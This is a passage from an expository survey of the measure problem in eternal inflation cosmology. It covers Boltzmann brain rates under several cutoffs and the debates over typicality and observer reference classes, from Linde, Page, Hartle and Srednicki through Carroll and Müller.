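In *Stationary Measure in the Multiverse*, Linde, Vanchurin and Winitzki (2008) replied that Bousso and colleagues worked in the wrong order when they grouped all observers who see the same temperature and then gave the group a single delay. They instead restart the clock separately for each distinguishable history, and only afterwards add up the histories that lead to a given temperature. In a simplified version, they write each history as a string of digits, with a one for each stage of inflation in which a quantum jump pushed the field forwards and a zero for each stage in which it pushed the field back. Each jump leaves a slightly lower or higher density of matter on a particular length scale, and later jumps can't erase it. An early cold spot therefore has its own history and its own delay, and is not given extra weight for cooling that has not happened. A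 mild preference for lower temperatures remains, proportional to $1/T^3$.

The authors also tested the stationary measure on ordinary experiments. With an unadjusted proper-time cutoff, observers who see an unstable particle decay slightly sooner get far more weight, so every such particle should decay almost immediately. The stationary measure cancels this extra weight and restores the usual probabilities, as long as the comparison stays within one type of vacuum.

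Boltzmann brains are still rare, but now because growth in their number after their production becomes stationary adds nothing to their weight. Brains are most likely to occur in matter at about 300 K, since hotter surroundings would kill them and colder ones make them much less likely to form. Linde and colleagues estimated the rate there as $\exp(-10^{40})$ for a 100-kilogram observer. They also allowed for brains that are computers in other vacua and may form much faster. Even then, ordinary observers outweigh brains if the highest-energy vacua decay into at least one habitable vacuum at a rate above about $\exp(-10^{20})$. This is much easier to satisfy than a condition on every vacuum, and they thought that many habitable vacua probably meet it.

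The reply answers the temperature objection, but it makes the measure depend on which histories count as distinguishable. Linde and colleagues considered counting only differences that someone could measure and left this for later work.

The measure also has a problem with the length of inflation. The formula of May 2007 gives each outcome a weight proportional to $e^{3N}$, so a small change in physics that makes inflation longer can raise the probability enormously. Such changes may also alter the strength of gravity or the density contrast, which is the size of the initial variations in density (about one part in 100,000 in our universe). The measure should then favor values of both at the extremes of what observers can tolerate, but De Simone and colleagues note that both are in the middle of the range. Linde and his co-authors replied that the problem arises only if the landscape allows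 inflation of unlimited length, and that nobody yet knew whether it does.

### Back to the scale-factor cutoff

In a 2008 paper, De Simone, Linde and four colleagues chose the scale-factor cutoff as a promising candidate. The cutoff avoids both the youngness paradox and the runaway in density contrast and gravity. Its bias towards youth is tiny because it measures time by the universe's expansion. Between 13 and 13.7 billion years the volume of our universe grew by about 15 per cent, so observers at the earlier age are favoured by only about that much, instead of by a factor of $\exp(10^{60})$.

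The drawback is that empty space must again decay quickly. With two vacua and a slow sink, Boltzmann brains outnumbered ordinary observers even when the vacuum decayed faster than it produced brains. De Simone and colleagues worked out what happens in a whole landscape. Let $\kappa_j$ be the total rate at which vacuum $j$ decays and $\kappa_j^{BB}$ the rate at which it produces brains, both per horizon volume per Hubble time. As in the three-vacuum example, the slowest-decaying vacuum, called the dominant vacuum $D$, repopulates all the others through rare upward jumps.

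In any other vacuum, the inflow of new space nearly balances decay. If $s_j$ is its share of the volume, the inflow is about $\kappa_j s_j$, and so is the number of ordinary observers if the vacuum is habitable. The number of brains is about $\kappa_j^{BB}s_j$. Ordinary observers therefore win in that vacuum if

$$\kappa_j^{BB} \ll \kappa_j .$$

This condition must hold in every vacuum that can support brains, including those where no ordinary observers evolve. If most vacua receive roughly equal inflows, as the paper assumes, a single vacuum that violates the condition is enough to make brains outnumber ordinary observers across the multiverse. Even $10^{500}$ vacua that satisfy it cannot offset that one, because a factor of that size still counts as roughly one.

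The dominant vacuum has to meet the stricter condition that its brains are rarer than its upward jumps:

$$\kappa_D^{BB} \ll \kappa_{\rm up} \sim e^{-S_D} ,$$

where $S_D$ is the entropy of the dominant vacuum. Upward jumps are then about as rare as full recurrences, and a vacuum fit for life would produce brains far more often than that. Making $D$ habitable would not help. It dominates because it lasts, not because new bubbles of it form quickly, so few ordinary observers would be born there.

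Probably the only way to avoid the problem is for $D$ to produce no brains at all. De Simone and colleagues found this plausible. The slowest-decaying vacuum is likely to have a very low energy and to be almost supersymmetric, which means that each type of particle has a partner of nearly equal mass. In such a world atoms are unstable and complex structures may be impossible. However, identifying the dominant vacuum could be very hard, because two vacua of almost equal energy that keep turning into each other can dominate together, even if each decays faster than some third vacuum.

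The zero-energy sinks pose a further problem because they last forever. If Boltzmann brains could form there at any rate above zero, they would always outnumber ordinary observers in this measure. The rate of thermal fluctuations falls to zero along with the vacuum energy, and the authors hoped that other quantum fluctuations in flat space would be irrelevant.

### Do vacua decay fast enough?

Linde cited a calculation of how fast vacua decay into collapsing space with negative energy. The rate depends on the mass of the gravitino, the hypothetical supersymmetric partner of the particle that carries gravity. For a mass of about 1 TeV, roughly a thousand times that of a proton, the rate is about $10^{-10^{34}}$. Boltzmann brains form at a rate of about $10^{-10^{50}}$, so the vacuum decays long before they appear. But the slowest decay rate that the theory allows for a vacuum like ours is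 about $10^{-10^{120}}$, and at that rate brains form long before the vacuum decays.

De Simone and colleagues compared a wider range of cases. As in Bousso and Freivogel's estimate, brains form faster in hotter vacua with smaller horizons. The table lists their estimates and Linde's from fastest to slowest. At this scale, it makes no difference whether the base is 10 or $e$.

| Process | Approximate rate |
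|---|---|
| Computer equivalent to a brain, at the theoretical limit of information storage | $\exp(-10^{16})$ |
| Computer equivalent to a brain, storing information as efficiently as a gas of massless particles | $\exp(-10^{21})$ |
| Slowest decay by changes in fluxes or branes, in one class of string vacua | $\exp(-10^{22})$ |
| Decay with a 1 TeV gravitino | $\exp(-10^{34})$ |
| One-kilogram human brain, horizon of 100,000 km | $\exp(-10^{51})$ |
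| Decay with the lightest gravitino considered | $\exp(-10^{56})$ to $\exp(-10^{60})$ |
| One-kilogram human brain in our vacuum | $\exp(-10^{69})$ |
| Slowest decay allowed for a vacuum like ours | $\exp(-10^{120})$ |

Boltzmann brains of flesh and blood are probably not a problem. The expansion of space would tear a human brain apart in a vacuum with a horizon smaller than about 100,000 km. A vacuum with a horizon of that size would still produce too many brains if the gravitino were very light, but a gravitino mass of a few hundred electronvolts is enough to prevent this, and models of inflation in string theory usually need a much heavier one. Our own vacuum would not produce too many brains even with the lightest gravitino, unless something weighing less than a millionth of a gram can count as a brain.

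The decays in the third row are faster still. They involve changes in the fluxes or in branes, which are extended objects in string theory. De Simone and colleagues took the limit of $\exp(-10^{22})$ from work by Freivogel, Lippert and others on one construction of de Sitter vacua, and noted that the limit does not cover some later versions of that construction.

But a Boltzmann brain might not be made of flesh. If any device that runs the right computation can have our experiences, the rate at which such brains form depends on how much information the device must hold. De Simone and colleagues estimate about $10^{16}$ bits. A human brain has some $10^{14}$ synapses, and specifying which of its $10^{11}$ neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits. A lifetime of watching high-definition video on several screens gives about the same total. A device that stores information as densely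 as a gas of massless particles would form slightly faster than the limit on decay, and one at the theoretical maximum density would form vastly faster.

It is doubtful that anything can think at the theoretical maximum. Such a device would have to be nearly as large as the horizon, and expansion would pull it apart unless its own gravity or a surrounding wall held it together. Each remedy works only in vacua with very particular properties. The paper identifies only one kind of system that might reach the limit and still store enough information, and it requires more than $10^{16}$ species of light particle. The paper concludes that the Boltzmann brain problem does not rule out the scale-factor cutoff, but that "the situation remains uncertain". It also notes that anyone confident of the measure can reverse the argument and use the fastest rate of brain formation to predict how quickly every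 vacuum in the landscape must decay.

All of this assumes that brains form at some rate above zero. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack argue in a 2015 paper that brains don't fluctuate into existence at all. On their view, the temperature of de Sitter space describes what a detector there would register, and once space has emptied out, nothing is left to register anything. Their argument requires a theory with infinitely many possible states, so it does not apply to the sealed box that Dyson and colleagues imagined in 2002.

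If Boddy and her co-authors are right, the condition $\kappa_j^{BB} \ll \kappa_j$ holds however slowly a vacuum decays. But upward jumps out of empty space look like the same kind of event as brain formation, so their argument seems to rule out both. Without upward jumps, the dominant vacuum could no longer repopulate the rest of the landscape, and the predictions of the scale-factor cutoff could again depend on how the universe began.

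## Whether one count is right and whether we may assume we are typical

Page (2006) answered Linde within the month in *Return of the Boltzmann Brains*, a short paper dated 15 November. He accepted that the proper-time measure keeps Boltzmann brains rare, but showed that they are no longer rare if we count the same universe in another simple way.

### Lucid years and senile years

Page imagines people who are lucid for 100 years and then senile for trillions of years. Their observations are frequent and mostly orderly while they are lucid, but rare and mostly disordered once they are senile. The senile phase lasts so long that each life contains far more disordered observations than orderly ones. But if the population grows fast enough, most observations at any given date are orderly, because so many people are young.

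Suppose that each person lives for a trillion years, lucid for the first 100 and senile afterwards, and that births grow by 2 per cent a year. Lucid people make orderly observations, and senile people make disordered ones a million times less often. Each life then contains 10,000 disordered observations for every orderly one. Yet at any date about 86 per cent of the living are under 100, and fewer than one in a million of the observations being made is disordered.

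In the cosmological version, a region of our vacuum is lucid while its stars shine and senile during the endless dark period in which only brains form. The fast-growing vacua supply the births. Linde's proper-time count works like a census on a fixed date. Page's alternative follows one connected region of our vacuum from its creation to its decay, and counts every observer in it. This brings back his earlier deadline, and brains win unless the half-life of the vacuum is less than about 20 billion years. (A region that is infinite in space needs a further cutoff, such as a finite comoving volume.)

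If the population eventually stopped growing and everyone lived out their lives, the totals would be finite, and disordered observations would outnumber orderly ones by 10,000 to one however we counted them. If the population grows forever, there is never a final total, and most of the people in any census are young, even though everyone spends most of their life senile.

Page argued that neither count is unambiguously natural, and he didn't claim that his was the true one. He wrote that our orderly observations are strong evidence against it, unless the universe is decaying that fast, and that in this respect it is worse than Linde's. In the published version of the sinks paper, Linde nevertheless treated Page's count as a rival proposal and objected that it ignores everyone born in later bubbles. He also defended proper time by arguing that chemical and biological processes follow ordinary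 clock time, not the distance between galaxies. That is a reason to prefer one clock over another, but not to take a census instead of following each region through its life.

Linde's comparison of average age with life expectancy leads to the same difficulty. He remarked that neither number is better, since economists need average age for their projections and insurers need life expectancy. But a cosmologist can't choose between the two counts by purpose, because both are meant for the same purpose, working out what we should expect to see.

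### Humans and jovians

Nobody could derive the right measure, so both sides judged measures by their results. Linde proposed treating the measure as part of the theory and dropping any measure whose predictions are obviously wrong. Bousso and colleagues likewise wanted to try simple, well-defined measures and eliminate those that conflict with observation. But a measure that predicts mostly Boltzmann brains still allows for some ordinary observers. It conflicts with what we see only in that it makes observers like us extremely rare, and this counts against it only if we may assume that we are typical.

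Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, argued that we may not assume we are typical. They imagine a theory that predicts intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere who far outnumber humans. They consider it absurd that we could dismiss this theory without looking at Jupiter, just by assuming that we are typical of intelligent beings in the solar system.

Hartle and Srednicki think the error, which they call the selection fallacy, is to multiply the theory's likelihood by $H/(H+J)$, where $H$ is the number of humans and $J$ the number of jovians. That would be correct if someone had picked one being at random from the whole solar system and it had turned out to be human, but no such selection took place. They add that they are both human, and that it would certainly be wrong to square the factor for that reason. They find the same fallacy in the arguments of Dyson and colleagues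 and of Bousso and Freivogel.

Hartle and Srednicki instead ask how likely a theory makes it that our data exist at all. By "our data" they mean every scrap of information that human science possesses, so brains with different memories are irrelevant. They illustrate the rule with a universe that goes through $N$ cycles, each either red or blue, with a probability $p_E$ that observers exist in any given cycle. If a theory $T$ says that $N_R$ of the cycles are red, the probability that somebody sees red is

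$$P(E,R\,|\,T) = 1-(1-p_E)^{N_R} .$$

If there are 1,000 cycles and each has a probability $p_E=0.5$ of containing observers, the probability that someone sees red is almost exactly 1 in a theory where every cycle is red, and 0.999 in a theory where only ten are. Seeing red therefore gives us almost no evidence about which theory is right. Someone who assumes that we are typical of all observers would say that the second theory gives us only a 1 per cent chance of seeing red, and would favour the all-red theory by 100 to 1. The two methods agree if observers are so rare that the universe probably contains at most one, but they disagree completely in an eternally inflating universe. Hartle and Srednicki accepted the consequence that our data can't distinguish between two models if both make it certain that those data exist somewhere.

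### Replies from probability and betting

In the theory with ten red cycles, it is also practically certain that somebody sees blue, so the probabilities of red and blue add up to nearly 2. Page (2007) argues in *Typicality Defended* that this shows Hartle and Srednicki calculated the wrong probabilities. Red and blue observers can both exist, but one observer at one time sees only one colour, so the probabilities of what *we* see must add up to 1. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) makes the same objection to their formula.

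Page agreed that nobody selected us at random, but thought we may calculate as if somebody had. Physicists who believe in many worlds similarly calculate as if a measurement picked out one branch, although they think all the branches are real. Page also warned that under Hartle and Srednicki's rule the best theory might be that everything possible exists, because that theory would make any data certain to occur.

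In *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, Garriga and Vilenkin (2007) defended typicality as a betting strategy. If everyone in a group bets that they are typical of it, most of them win. Ideally, the group consists of all observers with exactly the same information, who cannot tell themselves apart. In practice, one can use a wider group and narrow it when relevant information comes in.

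Garriga and Vilenkin also had an answer to the jovian example. Suppose one theory has 1,000 jovians for every human, and another has the same number of humans but no jovians. Before you know which you are, your existence favours the theory with jovians by a factor of 1,001, because it contains 1,001 times as many people you could be. Learning that you are human then favours the theory without them by the same factor. The two factors cancel, so you have learned nothing about whether jovians exist. Garriga and Vilenkin adopted this reasoning only for the sake of argument, and noted that it is controversial.

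This defence is risky for anyone who wants to use Boltzmann brains against a theory. Carroll (2017) points out in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that the same cancellation would remove the objection to a universe full of them. The usual argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, that we should reason as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. This makes our orderly experience extremely improbable in such a universe. The self-indication assumption, that we should reason as if drawn from all possible observers, raises the prior probability of the same universe in proportion to its population, which cancels that improbability. Carroll rejects self-indication because it would let us rule out thinly populated universes without collecting any data.

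### One laboratory among a billion

Bousso and colleagues objected that without typicality we could learn nothing even from ordinary experiments. Suppose one theory predicts that an electron's spin will be up with probability $\varepsilon$, and a rival predicts down with the same small probability. An experimenter who finds "up" normally rejects the first theory. But if $L$ laboratories perform the experiment, the probability that at least one finds "up" is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^L$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and $L=10^9$, about a thousand laboratories should find "up" even if the first theory is true, and the probability that none does is about $e^{-1000}$. Unless we assume that our laboratory is typical, finding "up" therefore doesn't count against the first theory.

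Repeating the experiment helps, but how often one must repeat it depends on the number of laboratories:

| "Up" results in a row | Probability in one given laboratory | In at least one of $10^9$ | In at least one of $10^{15}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 |
| 2 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.001 | almost exactly 1 |
| 3 | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 0.001 |

Nobody knows $L$, so nobody would know when to stop. Bousso and colleagues concluded that the rule "would put an end to experimental science".

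Hartle and Srednicki could accept this version of their rule only for exact copies. Their data include everything we know about our laboratory, so a laboratory on another planet with a different history doesn't count towards $L$. If ours is the only one with our records, $L$ is 1 and the probability is the usual $\varepsilon$. Bousso and colleagues also remark that building a second laboratory would make both experiments less conclusive, but this doesn't follow either, because the results of both would be part of our data. The objection succeeds in an eternally inflating universe, where no number of repetitions would be enough because every laboratory has infinitely many exact copies.

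Two years later, Srednicki and Hartle largely conceded this in *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009). They wrote that the probability that our data exist somewhere can't distinguish between theories of a very large universe, and that every laboratory experiment implicitly assumes some kind of typicality. But they still denied that typicality is a law. A theory describes the universe from outside and doesn't specify which of the many copies is us. To get predictions, we have to add a probability $\xi_A$ that we are copy $A$, which they call the xerographic distribution. Experiments then test the theory and this distribution together.

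They compare two assumptions about Boltzmann brains. If we are equally likely to be any copy, we are almost certainly brains, and we can't predict anything because what a brain sees next has nothing to do with its memories. If we assume that we are one of the copies close to a big bang, we can predict as usual, and each success supports the assumption. They say we don't know that we aren't brains.

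On this view, too many Boltzmann brains can't rule out a measure, because one can always keep the measure and assume that we are atypical. Azhar (2016), in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, similarly finds that typicality does not always give our observations the highest likelihood when several theories compete. Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, objects that typicality isn't an assumption one can test. He would instead include in the reference class exactly those observers one could be, given what one already knows, which is close to Garriga and Vilenkin's ideal group.

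### Russian in Moscow

Linde also suggested the more modest approach of taking some facts about ourselves as given and asking what else we should expect. He had long wondered why he was born in Moscow in the middle of the twentieth century, when more people live in other places and many more are alive now. He suspected that such questions might have no meaning. But someone born in Moscow can still expect people there to speak Russian, and would have something to explain if everybody spoke Chinese instead.

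In cosmology, this means taking what we already know as given and asking only about the next measurement. Before we knew the vacuum energy, we knew that we are made of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, and how large the initial variations in density were. Given those facts, only a narrow range of vacuum energies allows us to exist. A value a thousand times below the limit would have been surprising and needed an explanation. This reasoning doesn't require us to be typical of all intelligent life, so jovians don't affect it.

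The method excludes brains whose memories differ from ours, but it can't exclude brains that share all our memories, because we have no information that they lack. Carroll notes that a horizon-sized region of a long-lived universe is unlikely to contain more than one ordinary observer with exactly his data, but will contain vast numbers of fluctuated observers with the same data. If we ask Linde's question about the next observation, we should expect disorder in such a universe, and finding our room still there would be as surprising as finding that everyone in Moscow speaks Chinese.

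So Linde's modest approach leads back to the original problem. It greatly narrows the group in which we must be typical, to observers with the same data as us, but in eternal inflation that group is still infinite. We therefore still need a measure to find what fraction of them will see order next.

### Theories that undermine their own evidence

De Simone and colleagues treated every orderly observation as evidence against a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains. Carroll disagrees, because if we look again and the room is still there, we are left with a memory of having looked, and brains with that memory also form. In a universe that lasts long enough, they too outnumber the ordinary observers who share the memory. The same holds for observations of the cosmic background radiation, since a fluctuation can produce a telescope together with the photons that enter it.

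The disagreement depends on how far we trust recent memory. If we can rely on our memory of the last few seconds, an orderly result is evidence against a universe full of Boltzmann brains, but if we doubt even that memory, no observation can help settle the question.

Carroll therefore rejects theories of such universes as cognitively unstable, since anyone who believed one would have to distrust the evidence for it. He admits that such a theory could still be true, but proposes giving it a prior probability of zero or very close to it.

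He applies this to the whole theory. He argues that it isn't enough to keep the theory and assume, as Srednicki and Hartle do, that we are not among the brains, because that assumption depends on a fact about our past that we can't check. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) agrees that the instability threatens models with too many brains, even if we conclude, to avoid contradicting ourselves, that we must be ordinary observers.

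Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, finds it "a bit disturbing" to need a special principle and thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough. If the probabilities of all possible observations must add up to 1, a theory with vast numbers of disordered observations gives ours almost no probability. This works only because it compares us with observers whose data differ from ours, the step that the jovian example calls into question. Carroll avoids that comparison by considering only observers with our data, but then our data can't favor one theory over another, so he needs cognitive instability.

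### Induction instead of counting

Two papers from 2026 question whether the number of brains matters. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues that without a prior preference for some patterns over others, we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains even in a universe that contains none. With a suitable preference for simple patterns, even observers who know that their universe is full of brains will regard themselves as ordinary, so the number of brains is no reason to reject a model.

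The physicist Markus Müller defends a more radical version in *Realism about the external world*, a debate with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen. Müller holds that you are neither an ordinary observer nor a brain. You are a pattern of information, which both of them embody, just as the number five is neither the fingers of your left hand nor those of your right. If $x$ is your present state, written as a string of bits, the chance that you will learn $y$ next is

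$$P(y\,|\,x) = \frac{P(xy)}{P(x)} ,$$

where $P$ is larger for strings that short computer programs can produce. An ordinary life that continues as before is simpler to generate than one that suddenly dissolves into radiation. You should therefore expect the room to stay where it is, however many brains exist.

If Müller is right, cosmologists can't use Boltzmann brains to choose between measures, as Linde and his opponents both did. Müller's formula gives the preference for order a general basis, whereas Srednicki and Hartle simply chose a distribution that favours order. But his model is preliminary and assumes, among other things, that observers never forget anything.

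McQueen objects that a Boltzmann brain may not share our state. For Müller, a state has to contain more than conscious experience, since people in dreamless sleep still have a state, and that state must make it likely that they will wake. In another of Müller's examples, an insect is crawling over the edge of a table, and its state should make a fall likely. By the same reasoning, a Boltzmann brain's state may already contain traces of the near-empty space around it, at least in the outer layers of its cortex. Disintegration might then be the simplest continuation, and the formula would no longer show that the brain should expect an ordinary next moment.
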